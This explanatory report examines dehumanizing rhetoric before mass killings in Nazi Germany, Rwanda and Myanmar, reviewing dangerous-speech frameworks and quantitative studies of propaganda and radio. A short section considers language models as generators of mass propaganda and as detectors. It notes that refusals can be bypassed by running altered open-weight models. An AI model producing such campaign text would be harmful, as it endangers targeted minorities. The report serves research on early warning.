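# Dehumanizing rhetoric before mass violence: language models as amplifiers and as early warnings

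## What counts as dehumanizing rhetoric, and what could language models have to do with it?

Dehumanizing rhetoric is speech, writing or imagery that depicts a group of people as less than human, such as vermin, livestock, infection, demons or machines. It accompanied several of the worst mass killings of the past century. A Nazi newspaper drew a Jewish face on a worm inside an apple, Khmer Rouge officials in Cambodia called their enemies microbes, and Rwandan extremists called the Tutsi cockroaches. Psychologists, historians and lawyers study such language to understand how people come to accept killing, and they hope to notice the next campaign before the killing starts.

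A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Its makers have then trained it to follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. A user can ask it to draft a speech, translate the speech into another language, or judge whether somebody else's post degrades a minority. Both propagandists and people trying to catch them could use these abilities.

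### Rwanda in 1994 and Myanmar in 2017

Between April and July 1994, members of Rwanda's Hutu majority killed as many as one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Incitement to Genocide in International Law*. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that studies speech and violence between groups, gives a lower estimate of 500,000 to 800,000. The killers mainly used machetes, and they also killed Hutus who helped Tutsi or seemed to want to. Radio was the main medium for incitement. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on air in July 1993, nine months before the genocide, and at times its broadcasters gave out the names and locations of people they wanted dead. The state broadcaster's transmitters carried RTLM's programmes to villages across the country. The tabloid *Kangura* had been calling Tutsi *inyenzi*,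 cockroaches, for months.

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts, Myanmar's military began what it called clearance operations in the north of the state. Soldiers, joined by some local civilians, killed and raped civilians and burned villages. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided on 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges accepted that at least 10,000 people had died, more than 700,000 had fled to Bangladesh, and about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide to the judgment. No international court had previously found that a state had committed genocide, the journalist Deb Amos notes in *The Court Finally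 Said the Word* (2026). The six dissenting judges did not doubt that there had been serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. Myanmar maintains that it was fighting terrorism, and its government called the ruling a "great disappointment", the news agency AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

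In Myanmar the main medium was Facebook. The Gambia, the West African state that brought the genocide case against Myanmar, alleged that the military produced anti-Rohingya hate speech and spread it on the platform, which then reached people across the country, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The judges devoted one part of their findings of fact to a "Facebook military network".

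### What it means to dehumanize someone

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two ways of denying people their humanity. Likening them to animals denies them the traits that people consider uniquely human, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) lists as rationality, civility, refinement, maturity and moral sensibility. Likening them to machines or objects denies them traits such as warmth, emotional depth and openness, which people consider part of human nature even if other animals share them. Both kinds of denial come in degrees.

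Mind denial is a related idea. Heather Gray and colleagues found in 2007 that people judge others' minds on two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and pursue goals, and experience, the capacity to feel. Denying a group either capacity dehumanizes it. People rank animals below humans mostly on agency and objects below humans on experience, so the scheme roughly matches Haslam's, though it leaves out manners and morals.

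Campaigns of mass killing rely heavily on comparing victims to animals. UN News' *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026) reports that The Gambia's lawyers told the International Court of Justice that Myanmar military officials had called the Rohingya dogs. Speakers can also make the comparison without naming an animal. In 2017 the Brazilian politician Jair Bolsonaro gave a Black man's weight in *arrobas*, a unit that Brazilian farmers use for cattle. Other dehumanizing rhetoric makes an enemy seem stronger than human and more frightening, as when wartime propagandists in Japan and the United States each drew the other side as demons.

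Scholars disagree about how much dehumanizing rhetoric reflects what perpetrators believe. Killers often accuse their victims of crimes, then punish and humiliate them, which would make no sense if they thought the victims were rats. Critics such as the philosopher Kate Manne conclude that perpetrators see their victims as human enemies, and other critics read the vermin talk as metaphor. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith replies that perpetrators can believe their victims are human and not human at once. In Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* (2022), Smith cites Werner Catel, a German paediatrician who defended the killing of disabled children under the Nazis by saying they were not human, and who plainly meant it literally. Smith also finds that the psychologists' schemes fit Nazi antisemitism badly, since Nazi ideologues thought Jews were intelligent and highly competent.

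For Smith, dehumanization proper is an attitude that people can hold without voicing. Readers cannot tell from a text alone whether its author holds it. A researcher or a machine can examine only the depiction in the text, so this report uses "dehumanizing rhetoric" to mean that depiction, regardless of the author's attitude.

### When speech becomes dangerous

In the early 2000s the scholar Susan Benesch noticed that political leaders in very different countries had talked in similar ways in the months and years before major violence. Benesch named this category dangerous speech, meaning any expression, in words or pictures, that can make its audience more likely to condone or commit violence against another group. The definition includes condoning because even in the largest massacres only a small share of people do the killing, while many more approve or look on. It is based on risk because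 nobody can usually show that a particular speech caused a particular attack, and Benesch's project therefore describes the judgment that speech is dangerous as "an educated guess".

To make this guess, an analyst asks whether each of five elements adds to the danger: the message, the audience, the speaker, the medium and the context. Inflammatory content and a susceptible audience must always be present, but the other elements can be missing, as when an anonymous leaflet circulates among people who are already afraid. The analyst then places the message on a scale, and the project insists that only people who know the language and the society well can do this.

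Dehumanization is one of five recurring patterns, or hallmarks, that the project has found in such messages. The others are

- accusing the other group of planning the very violence that one's own side intends,
- presenting it as a threat to the group's purity or integrity,
- claiming that its men attack women and girls,
- and branding sympathizers as traitors.

No hallmark makes a message dangerous by itself, and dangerous speech can do without dehumanization entirely. Fear may do more of the work than contempt. Benesch, in *Countering Dangerous Speech*, puts the two together: audiences learn to see other people as less than human and also as mortal threats, so that killing looks like collective self-defence. (The political scientist Rhiannon Neilsen calls the portrayal of a group as lethal to one's own *toxification*.)

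On RTLM in the spring of 1994, "go to work" was a call to kill Tutsi. When a farm manager says the same words to a crew on an ordinary morning, nobody is in danger. The difference lies in the other four elements. RTLM's audience had been hearing the message "kill or be killed", the speaker was a popular station that had the government's help, the medium was a broadcast that reached remote villages, and the context was a civil war with massacres already under way. The phrase was dangerous although none of its words is dehumanizing, and "cockroaches" is harmless when a pest controller is talking about insects. This is why Benesch told the journalist Julia Angwin, in *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), that nobody can draw up a list of dangerous words.

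### Hate speech, dangerous speech and incitement to genocide

People use these three terms loosely, and the differences matter for anyone deciding what a machine should block or report.

Hate speech is the broadest and vaguest term. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. International law has no agreed definition. Plenty of hate speech carries no real risk of violence. There is also some dangerous speech that expresses no hatred. As the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) explains, a person who passes on a false rumour that a neighbouring group is about to attack may be sincerely frightened and wish nobody harm, but the rumour can make attacking that group look like self-defence.

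Incitement to genocide is a narrowly defined crime. Article III(c) of the 1948 Genocide Convention makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable. Incitement is public if the speaker addressed a number of people in a public place, or the population at large through mass media. It is direct if both speaker and listeners understood the words as a call to act. Prosecutors must prove intent, but need not prove that anyone obeyed or that a genocide followed.

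The hardest part of proving incitement to genocide is showing that the speech was direct. The Rwanda tribunal was not persuaded that the anti-Tutsi songs of the popular singer Simon Bikindi amounted to incitement. It convicted him for asking people over a loudspeaker in the countryside, during the genocide, whether they had killed the Tutsi there. In the tribunal's case against the Rwandan media, appeal judges held that only RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April 1994, when the genocide began, met the standard. In the Myanmar judgment, the court considered anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors bearing on genocidal intent, but held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. In Rwanda, a warning system that flagged only speech meeting the legal test would therefore have raised no alarm until the killing had begun.

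Between hate speech and incitement to genocide lies a wider offence. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred where it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. To keep governments from stretching that duty to cover their critics, experts whom the United Nations brought together proposed a threshold test in a document called the Rabat Plan of Action. It has six factors:

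1. Context: the social and political situation at the time.
2. Speaker: the person's or organization's standing with that particular audience.
3. Intent: recklessness and negligence are not enough.
4. Content and form: how provocative and direct the statement was, in what style, with what arguments.
5. Extent, or reach: how public the statement was, how often it went out and by what means, and whether the audience was able to act on it.
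6. Likelihood of harm, including how imminent it was: a reasonable probability that the audience would act.

Four of the six Rabat criteria closely resemble elements of Benesch's framework, but intent has no counterpart there. The Rabat test is also much stricter. According to OHCHR's one-pager on "incitement to hatred" (2022), a statement must meet all six criteria to amount to a crime, whereas two of Benesch's five can be enough for speech to count as dangerous. The stricter test is reasonable because a Rabat finding can send someone to prison, while the Dangerous Speech Project does not want dangerous speech made a crime at all.

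### Where a language model comes in

A model can write dehumanizing rhetoric, it can decline to write it, and it can pick it out in what other people have written.

When a language model writes dehumanizing rhetoric, it supplies the message. It can turn one rumour into forty versions, in several languages, each aimed at a different town or age group. A person running many accounts can then post them as if they came from many neighbours. The model cannot supply a history of massacre or a frightened population. Where those already exist, a campaign might still lack easily produced text, but it might not. The Rwandan radio station RTLM filled a year of airtime without a language model.

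A refusal is a model declining to carry out a request. Developers produce refusals mainly through training, by rewarding the model for turning down certain kinds of request, and many add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. The model seldom has information about who is asking or where the text will end up, so it receives the message but has to infer Benesch's other four elements. A prosecutor translating old broadcasts and a militia's press officer may type much the same thing. Refusals also hold only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and alter it on their own machine.

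A classifier is a system that sorts texts into categories, here dehumanizing and not dehumanizing. Some classifiers are small programs built for this one task, but a general language model can also do it if given a definition and a text. Classifiers typically produce a score, and a person chooses the score above which a text is flagged. Lowering this cut-off catches more real cases but also produces more false positives, which are flags on harmless text. When the thing being looked for is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its flags. Suppose, for illustration, that one post in a thousand is dehumanizing, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 posts, it will flag 90 real cases and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be right. Classifiers also tend to perform worse in low-resource languages,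 which have little digital text to learn from. Kinyarwanda, the language of RTLM, and Burmese both have far less digital text than English.

Monitoring means following speech in a place over weeks or years to look for a change, rather than judging a single post. Analysts often use a classifier to do the counting. A company that runs a model on its own servers could monitor requests in the same way and notice, for example, that users in one region have begun asking for material against one minority. It could not see what people do with a model they have downloaded. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, the speech that comes just before violence is the easiest to recognize because it tends to be explicit by then, while speech from months or years earlier is often ambiguous and coded. Detection is therefore likely to work best when there is the least time left to act on it.

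The first question is whether language models could make a new campaign of this kind faster, larger or more persuasive, and whether refusals do much to prevent that. The second is whether models could detect such a campaign early enough, and with few enough false alarms, for somebody to act. If dehumanizing rhetoric only accompanies mass violence and does little to cause it, then amplifying it matters much less than people fear, but a rise in it could still be a useful warning.

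## Does dehumanizing language rise before mass killing?

A rise in dehumanizing rhetoric can warn of mass killing only if it comes before the killing. Writers on genocide often assume that it does. David J. Simon of Yale University argues that a campaign of dehumanizing rhetoric came before almost every mass killing of non-combatants, according to the Johannesburg Holocaust & Genocide Centre's *Pathologies of Exclusion*, which introduces Simon's article on Rwanda and the Holocaust. But such rhetoric can come before a killing without becoming more common. If a newspaper printed the same slur every week for the twenty years before a massacre, nobody could have used the slur to tell the last year from the other nineteen. Finding a rise requires counting dated texts over a long period. Few researchers have done this, and most of them had to work with whatever texts happened to survive.

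### Nazi propaganda, 1927–1945

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, tested two views of mind denial by counting how often Nazi propagandists used words for mental states when they wrote about Jews. If denying people's minds makes it easier to kill them, words for Jews' thoughts and feelings should have become rarer in the years before the Holocaust. Critics argue that perpetrators see their victims as human enemies with wicked intentions, in which case there should be no steady trend.

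Landry and colleagues took their material from the German Propaganda Archive, an online collection of Nazi posters, pamphlets, articles and speeches in English translation. Mere, who did not yet know the research questions, read every document and copied out the passages about Jews, using a manual to decide doubtful cases such as "international finance". This produced 57,011 words from 140 texts, dated between November 1927 and April 1945. A program then counted the words that appear in the Mind Perception Dictionary, a list of 326 terms related to agency ("plan", "think") or experience ("hurt", "enjoy"). The researchers grouped the text by month and dropped months with fewer than 100 words, which left 58.

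They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces went from limited shootings to killing Jewish civilians indiscriminately in Belarus and Lithuania. They then fitted a segmented regression, which is a straight line that may break at one chosen date:

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁·*t* + *b*₂·*event* + *b*₃·(*time after event*) + *error*

*y* is the percentage of a month's words that are on the list, and *t* numbers the months from 1 to 210. *Event* is 0 before July 1941 and 1 from then on. The time after the event is 0 until this break, then counts the months that follow. Before the break, the line starts at *b*₀ and rises or falls by *b*₁ each month. At the break, the line can jump by *b*₂, and its slope becomes *b*₁ + *b*₃. The error is the difference between *y* and the line.

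For comparison, Mere also extracted passages from the same documents that had nothing to do with Jews. These are the estimates for both sets:

| | Experience words, about Jews | Experience words, other passages | Agency words, about Jews | Agency words, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly trend before July 1941 (*b*₁) | −0.004 (p = .032) | +0.01 (p < .001) | −0.002 (p = .23) | +0.01 (p < .001) |
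| Jump in July 1941 (*b*₂) | +0.32 (p = .22) | −0.20 (p = .40) | +0.47 (p = .04) | +0.45 (p = .036) |
| Change in trend afterwards (*b*₃) | +0.009 (p = .24) | −0.02 (p = .03) | +0.01 (p = .064) | −0.02 (p = .008) |

The p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if nothing had really changed. Researchers usually treat values under .05 as statistically significant.

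Before the killing began, experience words became rarer in passages about Jews. They became more common in other passages, so the propagandists had not simply adopted a drier style. Words for negative emotions showed no trend, which counts against the idea that the decline in experience words only reflects growing hostility. The change looks real, but it is tiny. A slope of −0.004 percentage points per month adds up to about two-thirds of a percentage point over the 164 months before July 1941, or six or seven words in every thousand.

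The rise in agency words is harder to interpret. Their share jumped by 0.47 percentage points in passages about Jews, but by almost as much in the other passages, so the jump was probably not specific to Jews. Afterwards, agency words kept increasing marginally in the passages about Jews and declined in the others. Landry and colleagues suspect that propagandists had begun to portray Jews as cunning demons, perhaps to give the killers a justification, or because the war was going badly. This fits the changes in individual words after July 1941, when "plans", "infernal" and "evil" became more frequent and "love" and "benevolent" became rarer.

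The method can also count hostile language as humanizing, because its dictionary lists "hatred" as an experience word. A propagandist who accuses Jews of burning with hatred scores as granting them feelings, and a monitor that relied on the dictionary would record a drop in dehumanization.

The gaps in the data are a bigger problem. Of the 210 months, 102 have no text in the archive and another 50 have too little. Landry and colleagues put the missing share at 81% for the period before the killing began and 44% for the period after it, so the trend for the earlier period, more than thirteen years long, rests on 30 scattered months. Landry told Newsweek that much propaganda was lost in the war, that even more remains untranslated, and that material is scarcest for 1927 to 1933, when the Nazis were still a fringe party. A few unusual pamphlets from those years could change the slope of the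 whole trend line. The trend also combines texts from a small party looking for votes with texts from a government at war, which had different reasons to write about anybody's feelings.

Landry and colleagues registered their two main analyses in advance but did not adjust for the number of tests. A simple correction for just those two analyses would lower the significance threshold to .025, and the fall in experience words (p = .032) would no longer be significant. The team calls its results "suggestive rather than conclusive", and Landry told Courthouse News that they had not found causation.

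Some of Landry and colleagues' secondary counts may matter more for a warning system. Words about health, purity and death all became more common in passages about Jews before July 1941, which fits the propagandists' habit of describing Jews as a plague. Threat words were more common after that date than before it, but Landry and colleagues compared only the two averages, so the increase could have begun before or after the invasion of the Soviet Union.

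### Toxification as the warning sign

Researchers may have been measuring the wrong thing, because dehumanization is so common that using it as a warning sign will produce too many false alarms. Neilsen (2015), in *'Toxification' as a more precise early warning sign for genocide than dehumanization*, points out that people dehumanize one another in many situations that never lead to violence. *Splitting Hairs to Prevent Genocide* (2022), a short article by Holly Scala for the Human Rights Research Center, lists everyday examples, such as hospital staff referring to patients by their room numbers.

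Neilsen's alternative is toxification. Dehumanization suggests that killing the members of a group may be allowed, while toxification suggests that killing them is necessary because the group will otherwise destroy the speaker's own people. For example, comparing a minority to cattle expresses contempt without implying that the group must be killed, whereas comparing it to a spreading infection also implies that it should be eliminated.

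This is plausible, and it fits the rise in health and purity words in Nazi propaganda. But Neilsen illustrates the idea with two twentieth-century genocides and calls it the start of a research agenda. Showing that one sign is more precise than another requires counting false alarms, which can't be done by studying only places where genocide took place. Researchers would also have to look for toxification where no mass killing followed.

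The boundary between dehumanization and toxification is also hard to draw. Scala classes "cockroaches" and "vermin" as toxification because people exterminate vermin. If that is right, much of what other researchers have recorded as dehumanization is toxification, and the two signs will tend to rise and fall together. Coders who disagree about the boundary would also date the two signs differently from the same broadcasts.

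### Rwandan radio before and during the genocide

In Rwanda, the question is whether broadcasters' language got worse before 6 April 1994 or only afterwards. *Tuning in to the RTLM* (Roozen and Shulman, 2014) counted words in 59 English transcripts of broadcasts by the extremist radio station RTLM, grouped by whether they aired before, early in or late in the genocide. It found that the broadcasters increasingly dehumanized the Tutsi as the conflict grew. *Airwave Echoes* (Morales Furuta, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that used software to score the tone of RTLM transcripts, also found that derogatory language increased as the genocide went on.

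Two of Roozen and Shulman's three periods fall after the killing had started. Dehumanizing language could therefore show an upward trend across all three even if it rose too late to serve as a warning.

If Neilsen is right, toxifying language should have surged in the months before April 1994. Scala looked for this rise in a 2020 thesis and found that the surge came in the middle of the summer instead, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), the mainly Tutsi rebel army, was winning the war. Scala interprets this as an attempt to frighten Hutus into joining the fight if they had not yet taken part.

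Scala agrees with Roozen and Shulman that the language grew worse during the killing, and differs only on what happened beforehand. Scala's result also resembles one from Germany, where threat words were more common in the period when the war was turning against the Nazis. Talk of a mortal threat may be a better sign of how a war is going than of a coming massacre. That would count against Neilsen's argument, but a student thesis on one country and a comparison of two averages are weak evidence for it.

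All of this work relies on a poor record, because nobody monitored RTLM systematically at the time. The BBC's listening station in Nairobi and its American counterpart in Kinshasa were out of range, and neither was equipped to follow broadcasts in Kinyarwanda. *Studying “Radio Machete”* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019) reviewed nine studies of the surviving broadcasts and found four recurring weaknesses in the research.

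Most of the studies cover only RTLM and leave out Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster, although the two stations shared frequencies, equipment and staff. Radio Rwanda's more moderate journalists gradually left, and by the time the genocide began both stations carried similarly extreme material. This is a serious omission for research on warning signs, because a shift at the more restrained state station might have been more informative than extremism at RTLM, which was expected because Hutu hard-liners had founded the station to be extreme.

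The samples are also convenience samples. Three online databases hold transcripts, but none is complete, and they number the same tapes differently. As a result, scholars have analysed different sets of files while calling all of them "the transcripts". The political scientist Omar McDoom used a sample of more than 400,000 words that covered only 55 of RTLM's 361 days on air, and did not specify which tapes it contained. Richards and colleagues compared the databases by hand and listed 617 files, 365 in Kinyarwanda and the rest in French or English.

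The studies' reliance on translations is another problem. Richards and colleagues could find no online translation for 223 of the 365 Kinyarwanda files, and only one of the nine studies made systematic use of the originals. Many of the translations are extracts or summaries that leave out whatever the translator thought unimportant. Roozen and Shulman acknowledge that their sample includes especially damning excerpts that lawyers submitted as evidence at the Rwanda tribunal. If one period has more of these excerpts than another, its language will look more extreme for that reason alone.

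Differences between translators could also create a false trend. One database names 18 translators for its 93 French and English transcripts. Some worked only on tapes from before the genocide and others only on tapes from its end. If the English vocabulary changes between the two periods, word counts cannot show whether the broadcasters changed their language or a different person was translating. Even "inyenzi", which most translators left in Kinyarwanda, appears as "cockroach" in at least three English transcripts, so a program that searches for only one of these words will miss cases.

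The last weakness is in how researchers coded the transcripts. Some read them without explaining how they sorted them, and others counted words without checking that the counts measured what they were supposed to. *Gukora* ("to work"), for example, only sometimes meant killing, so a count of it is of little use until someone has read each instance. Richards and colleagues recommend several coders, stated categories and published measures of how often the coders agree. They expect better methods to produce a more complicated picture, though they do not claim that these would overturn the existing results.

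Landry and colleagues' study of Germany has several of the same faults, since it also relied on word counts from translated texts that one person had extracted. The rise may still be real in both countries. But the claim that dehumanizing language increased *before* the killing depends on the early part of each record. In Germany that part has the fewest texts, and in Rwanda it may partly reflect who was translating.

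### Comparing several campaigns

Two larger comparisons suggest that such language is a regular feature of mass killing, although they say less about when it rises.

Saucier and Akers (2018), in *Democidal Thinking*, collected statements by the leaders responsible for 20 campaigns of mass killing, from the Terror in revolutionary France to Bosnia in the 1990s. Dehumanization was one of ten themes that appeared in at least two-thirds of the cases. They concluded that the danger comes from many such themes working together rather than from any single one. Their results give some reason to doubt Neilsen's proposal. The theme closest to toxification, the fear that the enemy will annihilate "our people", appeared in at least half of the cases but fewer than two-thirds. Monitoring only for this theme would have missed more of the campaigns than monitoring for dehumanization. The comparison is rough,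 because Saucier and Akers treated disease metaphors, which Neilsen might well count as toxification, as a separate theme. They also pooled statements from before the killing with statements made during it, so their results do not show the order in which the themes appeared.

Owen (2021) offers a sequence in *A Terrible War of Defence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Owen read speeches, newspapers, diaries and military orders from Germany, Rwanda and Serbia, and distinguished two uses of dehumanization. *Motivational* dehumanization presents a group as a danger that people must destroy, and is close to Neilsen's toxification. *Legitimising* dehumanization makes killing easier to bear by denying that the victims count as people.

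In Owen's account, the dehumanizing images are usually old. A German writer compared Jews to bacilli in 1886, and a Serbian epic of 1847 that described Muslims as a plague was still taught in schools in the early 1990s. Political leaders later take up these images during a real or invented military threat. The occasion in Rwanda was the RPF's invasion of 1990, and in Serbia the break-up of Yugoslavia. The language then spreads through the army, the civil service and the press. Dehumanization that legitimises violence becomes more evident once the killing is under way. Owen therefore agrees with Neilsen that the language of mortal threat comes first and can serve as an early warning.

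Landry and colleagues' data suggest, if anything, the opposite order from Owen's for the same country. In their texts the denial that Jews had feelings came before July 1941, and the portrayal of Jews as scheming and malevolent grew stronger afterwards. Owen worked from a much wider range of documents and could recognize metaphors that a dictionary-based count would miss. But Landry and colleagues had a rule for what to count, which matters because a researcher looking for threatening language before a genocide will generally find some. The increase in health and purity words before 1941 fits Owen's sequence, while the threat words fit it less well.

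Owen also quotes the political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators in Rwanda and found that talk of threat, danger and war was far more common than subhuman metaphors. Owen classes the genocides of Native Americans in California and Aboriginal Australians as cases with little or no motivational dehumanization. An absence of such language would therefore not have meant those groups were safe.

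The most recent quantitative work avoids some of the problems with archives. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Azerbaijan's President's Multilingual Discourse (2016–2026)*, Startsev gathered 6,969 articles from the Azerbaijani president's official website, nearly all available in Azerbaijani, Russian and English. Startsev trained a classifier on several hundred hand-labelled paragraphs and divided the decade into peaceful, pre-war, war and post-war periods around the 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. The share of paragraphs that dehumanized Armenians was highest in the pre-war period.

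This is the clearest quantitative sign of a peak before violence in any of these studies, and it comes from a long, dated record that includes the original language. But the peak came before a war, not a mass killing of civilians. Startsev also set the period boundaries knowing when the war began, while an analyst in 2019 could not have known that the period was "pre-war". The English versions contained fewer dehumanizing terms than the Azerbaijani and Russian ones, so a monitor who read only English would have underestimated the president's use of them.

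### How much lead time the data support

A useful warning needs lead time, the interval between when an observer could have noticed a change and when the killing began. Landry and colleagues' straight-line model for Nazi Germany provides none. The line falls by four words per 100,000 each month, and the average usable month contains fewer than a thousand words, so no reader in 1938 could have noticed the change. A straight line also has no point at which the danger begins, so the model could not have shown a sudden change in the spring of 1941 even if there had been one.

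For Rwanda, the surge Scala found in dehumanizing language came after the killing had started, so the lead time is negative. Roozen and Shulman's three periods are too broad to estimate a lead time from. Owen's sequence implies a lead of about three and a half years, from the RPF's invasion in October 1990 to April 1994, and the underlying images are older. For Azerbaijan, Startsev places the peak in the pre-war period as a whole but doesn't specify a month.

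The only lead time anyone has measured in weeks is for the volume of posts. *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues, 2024) followed 989 Russian military bloggers and found that their posting rose by 8,925% in the two weeks before the invasion of February 2022. The study did not measure how the bloggers described Ukrainians, and it again concerned the start of a war rather than mass killing.

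The Dangerous Speech Project may well be right that speech becomes explicit shortly before violence, but none of these counts is fine-grained enough to test that. At most, they suggest that the threatening language leaders adopt when they are at war or fear one tends to appear several years before mass killing. Leaders in many countries have talked this way without any mass killing, so this language can be identified as an early sign only after the killing has happened.

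## Does the rhetoric cause violence, or only accompany it?

Dehumanizing language could come before every massacre without causing any of them. Leaders who have decided to kill a minority often dehumanize it in broadcasts first, and a war can cause both the rhetoric and the killing. To test whether the language contributes to the violence, researchers need to compare similar places, some that received the propaganda and some that did not. Rwanda came close to allowing this comparison because its hills blocked radio signals in some areas but not others.

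### How hills blocked RTLM

RTLM broadcast on FM, and hills blocked its signal from reaching some villages. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses these gaps in reception to estimate how much of the violence the station caused.

Simply comparing villages that could receive RTLM with villages that couldn't would have been misleading, because the founders probably chose their transmitter sites to reach as many Hutus as possible. The main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, where leading extremist politicians had their base. Fewer Tutsi lived in the north to begin with, and the rebel army advanced from there, so the north had less violence for reasons unrelated to radio. Yanagizawa-Drott got around this as follows:

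1. Software that broadcast engineers use predicted the signal strength for every 90-metre square of the country, from the height and power of RTLM's two transmitters and a digital map of the terrain. This gave the share of each village's area that had reception, which averaged 18.5%.
2. Each village was compared only with others in the same commune, a local district.
3. A regression adjusted for the village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and its ruggedness, since all of these affect reception and might also affect violence.

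The remaining variation in reception depends mostly on whether a hill blocks the signal. Because no one chose where the hills are, the comparison resembles an experiment that assigns radio reception to villages at random. Yanagizawa-Drott could not prove that the remaining variation was random, but checked that it was unrelated to a village's population, its slope, or its distance from towns, roads and the border.

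To measure violence, Yanagizawa-Drott counted prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, the community courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try genocide suspects. In the country as a whole, these courts prosecuted about 77,000 people as organizers or members of militias and similar groups ("militia violence") and about 433,000 as ordinary civilians who killed or attacked people ("individual violence"). Usable data existed for 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. The basic equation was

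log(*prosecutions*) = *β*·*coverage* + *controls* + *commune* + *error*

where *coverage* runs from 0 to 1 and *β* is the effect of going from no reception to full reception. For all violence together, *β* was 0.484 with every control included. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means that full coverage multiplied prosecutions by *e*^0.484, or about 1.62. Hardly any village had full coverage, though. For a typical difference in coverage between villages, about 22 percentage points, the increase was around 12%.

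Prosecutions are an imperfect measure, since a village where everyone died has no witnesses. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore also checked a household survey from 1999 and 2000 and found that surveyed women in villages with RTLM reception had lost more of their children. Most of the extra deaths were of sons, which is consistent with a genocide that targeted men and boys more than women and girls.

### From one village to 51,000 people

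The national figure is based on what the equation predicts if coverage were zero everywhere. An average village had coverage of 0.185 and 330 people prosecuted for individual violence. The coefficient for individual violence is 0.418, so without RTLM the equation predicts 330 × *e*^(−0.418 × 0.185), or about 305 people. The difference of about 25 people is the station's estimated contribution. Yanagizawa-Drott did this calculation for each village, added up the results and scaled them to the whole country, repeating the procedure 500 times with slightly different coefficients to allow for uncertainty.

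The estimates for militia violence also had to account for spillovers, which are effects of radio reception in one village on violence in another. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM, even after controlling for the villages' own reception. If the share of nearby people with reception rose by 18 percentage points, participation in militia violence rose by about 48%. This is large compared with the direct effect because many more people lived in the neighbouring villages, about 96,600 in total, than in the average village itself, which had about 4,850. Per person, reception in neighbouring villages had about a fifth of the effect of reception in the village itself. There was no sign of an effect beyond 10 kilometres, and individual violence showed no statistically significant spillover at any distance.

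| | People prosecuted | Predicted without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 (7.7%) |
| Militia violence, with spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 (29.0%) |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 (6.5%) |
| All violence | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 (9.9%) |

So spillovers account for about 16,000 militia members, nearly three times the direct effect. Militiamen who had heard the station may have gone to neighboring villages and persuaded others to join. The journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed killers who described young militiamen arriving by vehicle from the surrounding area to lead the larger operations. News of the broadcasts might also have spread by word of mouth, and it is not possible to separate the two effects with these data.

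People often quote the 10% without its wide margin of error. The spread of the 500 repetitions implies a range of very roughly 2% to 18%. More than half of the 51,000 comes from individual violence, where the coefficient is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Yanagizawa-Drott also estimates 50,000 deaths by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, but calls that assumption speculative.

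The estimate is also for the station's broadcasts as a whole. RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches, but it also reported rebel atrocities, named people to attack, and made clear that the new government would not punish anyone for killing or looting. Any of this may have moved a listener to join a militia, so studies of radio reception cannot measure how much the dehumanizing language contributed.

### Can reception stand in for listening?

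Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could have heard RTLM, not who heard it. Studies from Zambia and Kenya describe men carrying radios to the fields and listening in bars, markets and minibuses. If Rwandans did the same, people from two villages with very different reception could have heard much the same broadcasts, especially since many farmers worked on slopes, where reception is better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but only about 20% of the population had reception according to Yanagizawa-Drott's map.

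This is a fair description of how people use radios, but it weakens the finding less than it seems to. If people in villages without reception heard RTLM anyway, exposure differed less between villages than the map suggests, and the comparison should have found a smaller effect than the real one. Yanagizawa-Drott makes the same point about random errors in the map. Danning's objection requires errors that are correlated with violence, and Danning offers one possible source. A government scheme had moved many rural households either to hillsides or to valley bottoms, and the choice may have depended on the same terrain that shaped the predicted signal, though nobody has shown that it did.

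Danning also tested whether a village's RTLM coverage helps to predict its violence, by fitting Yanagizawa-Drott's model many times on three-quarters of the villages and predicting violence in the remaining quarter. Given two villages, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with RTLM coverage included and 64.5% without it.

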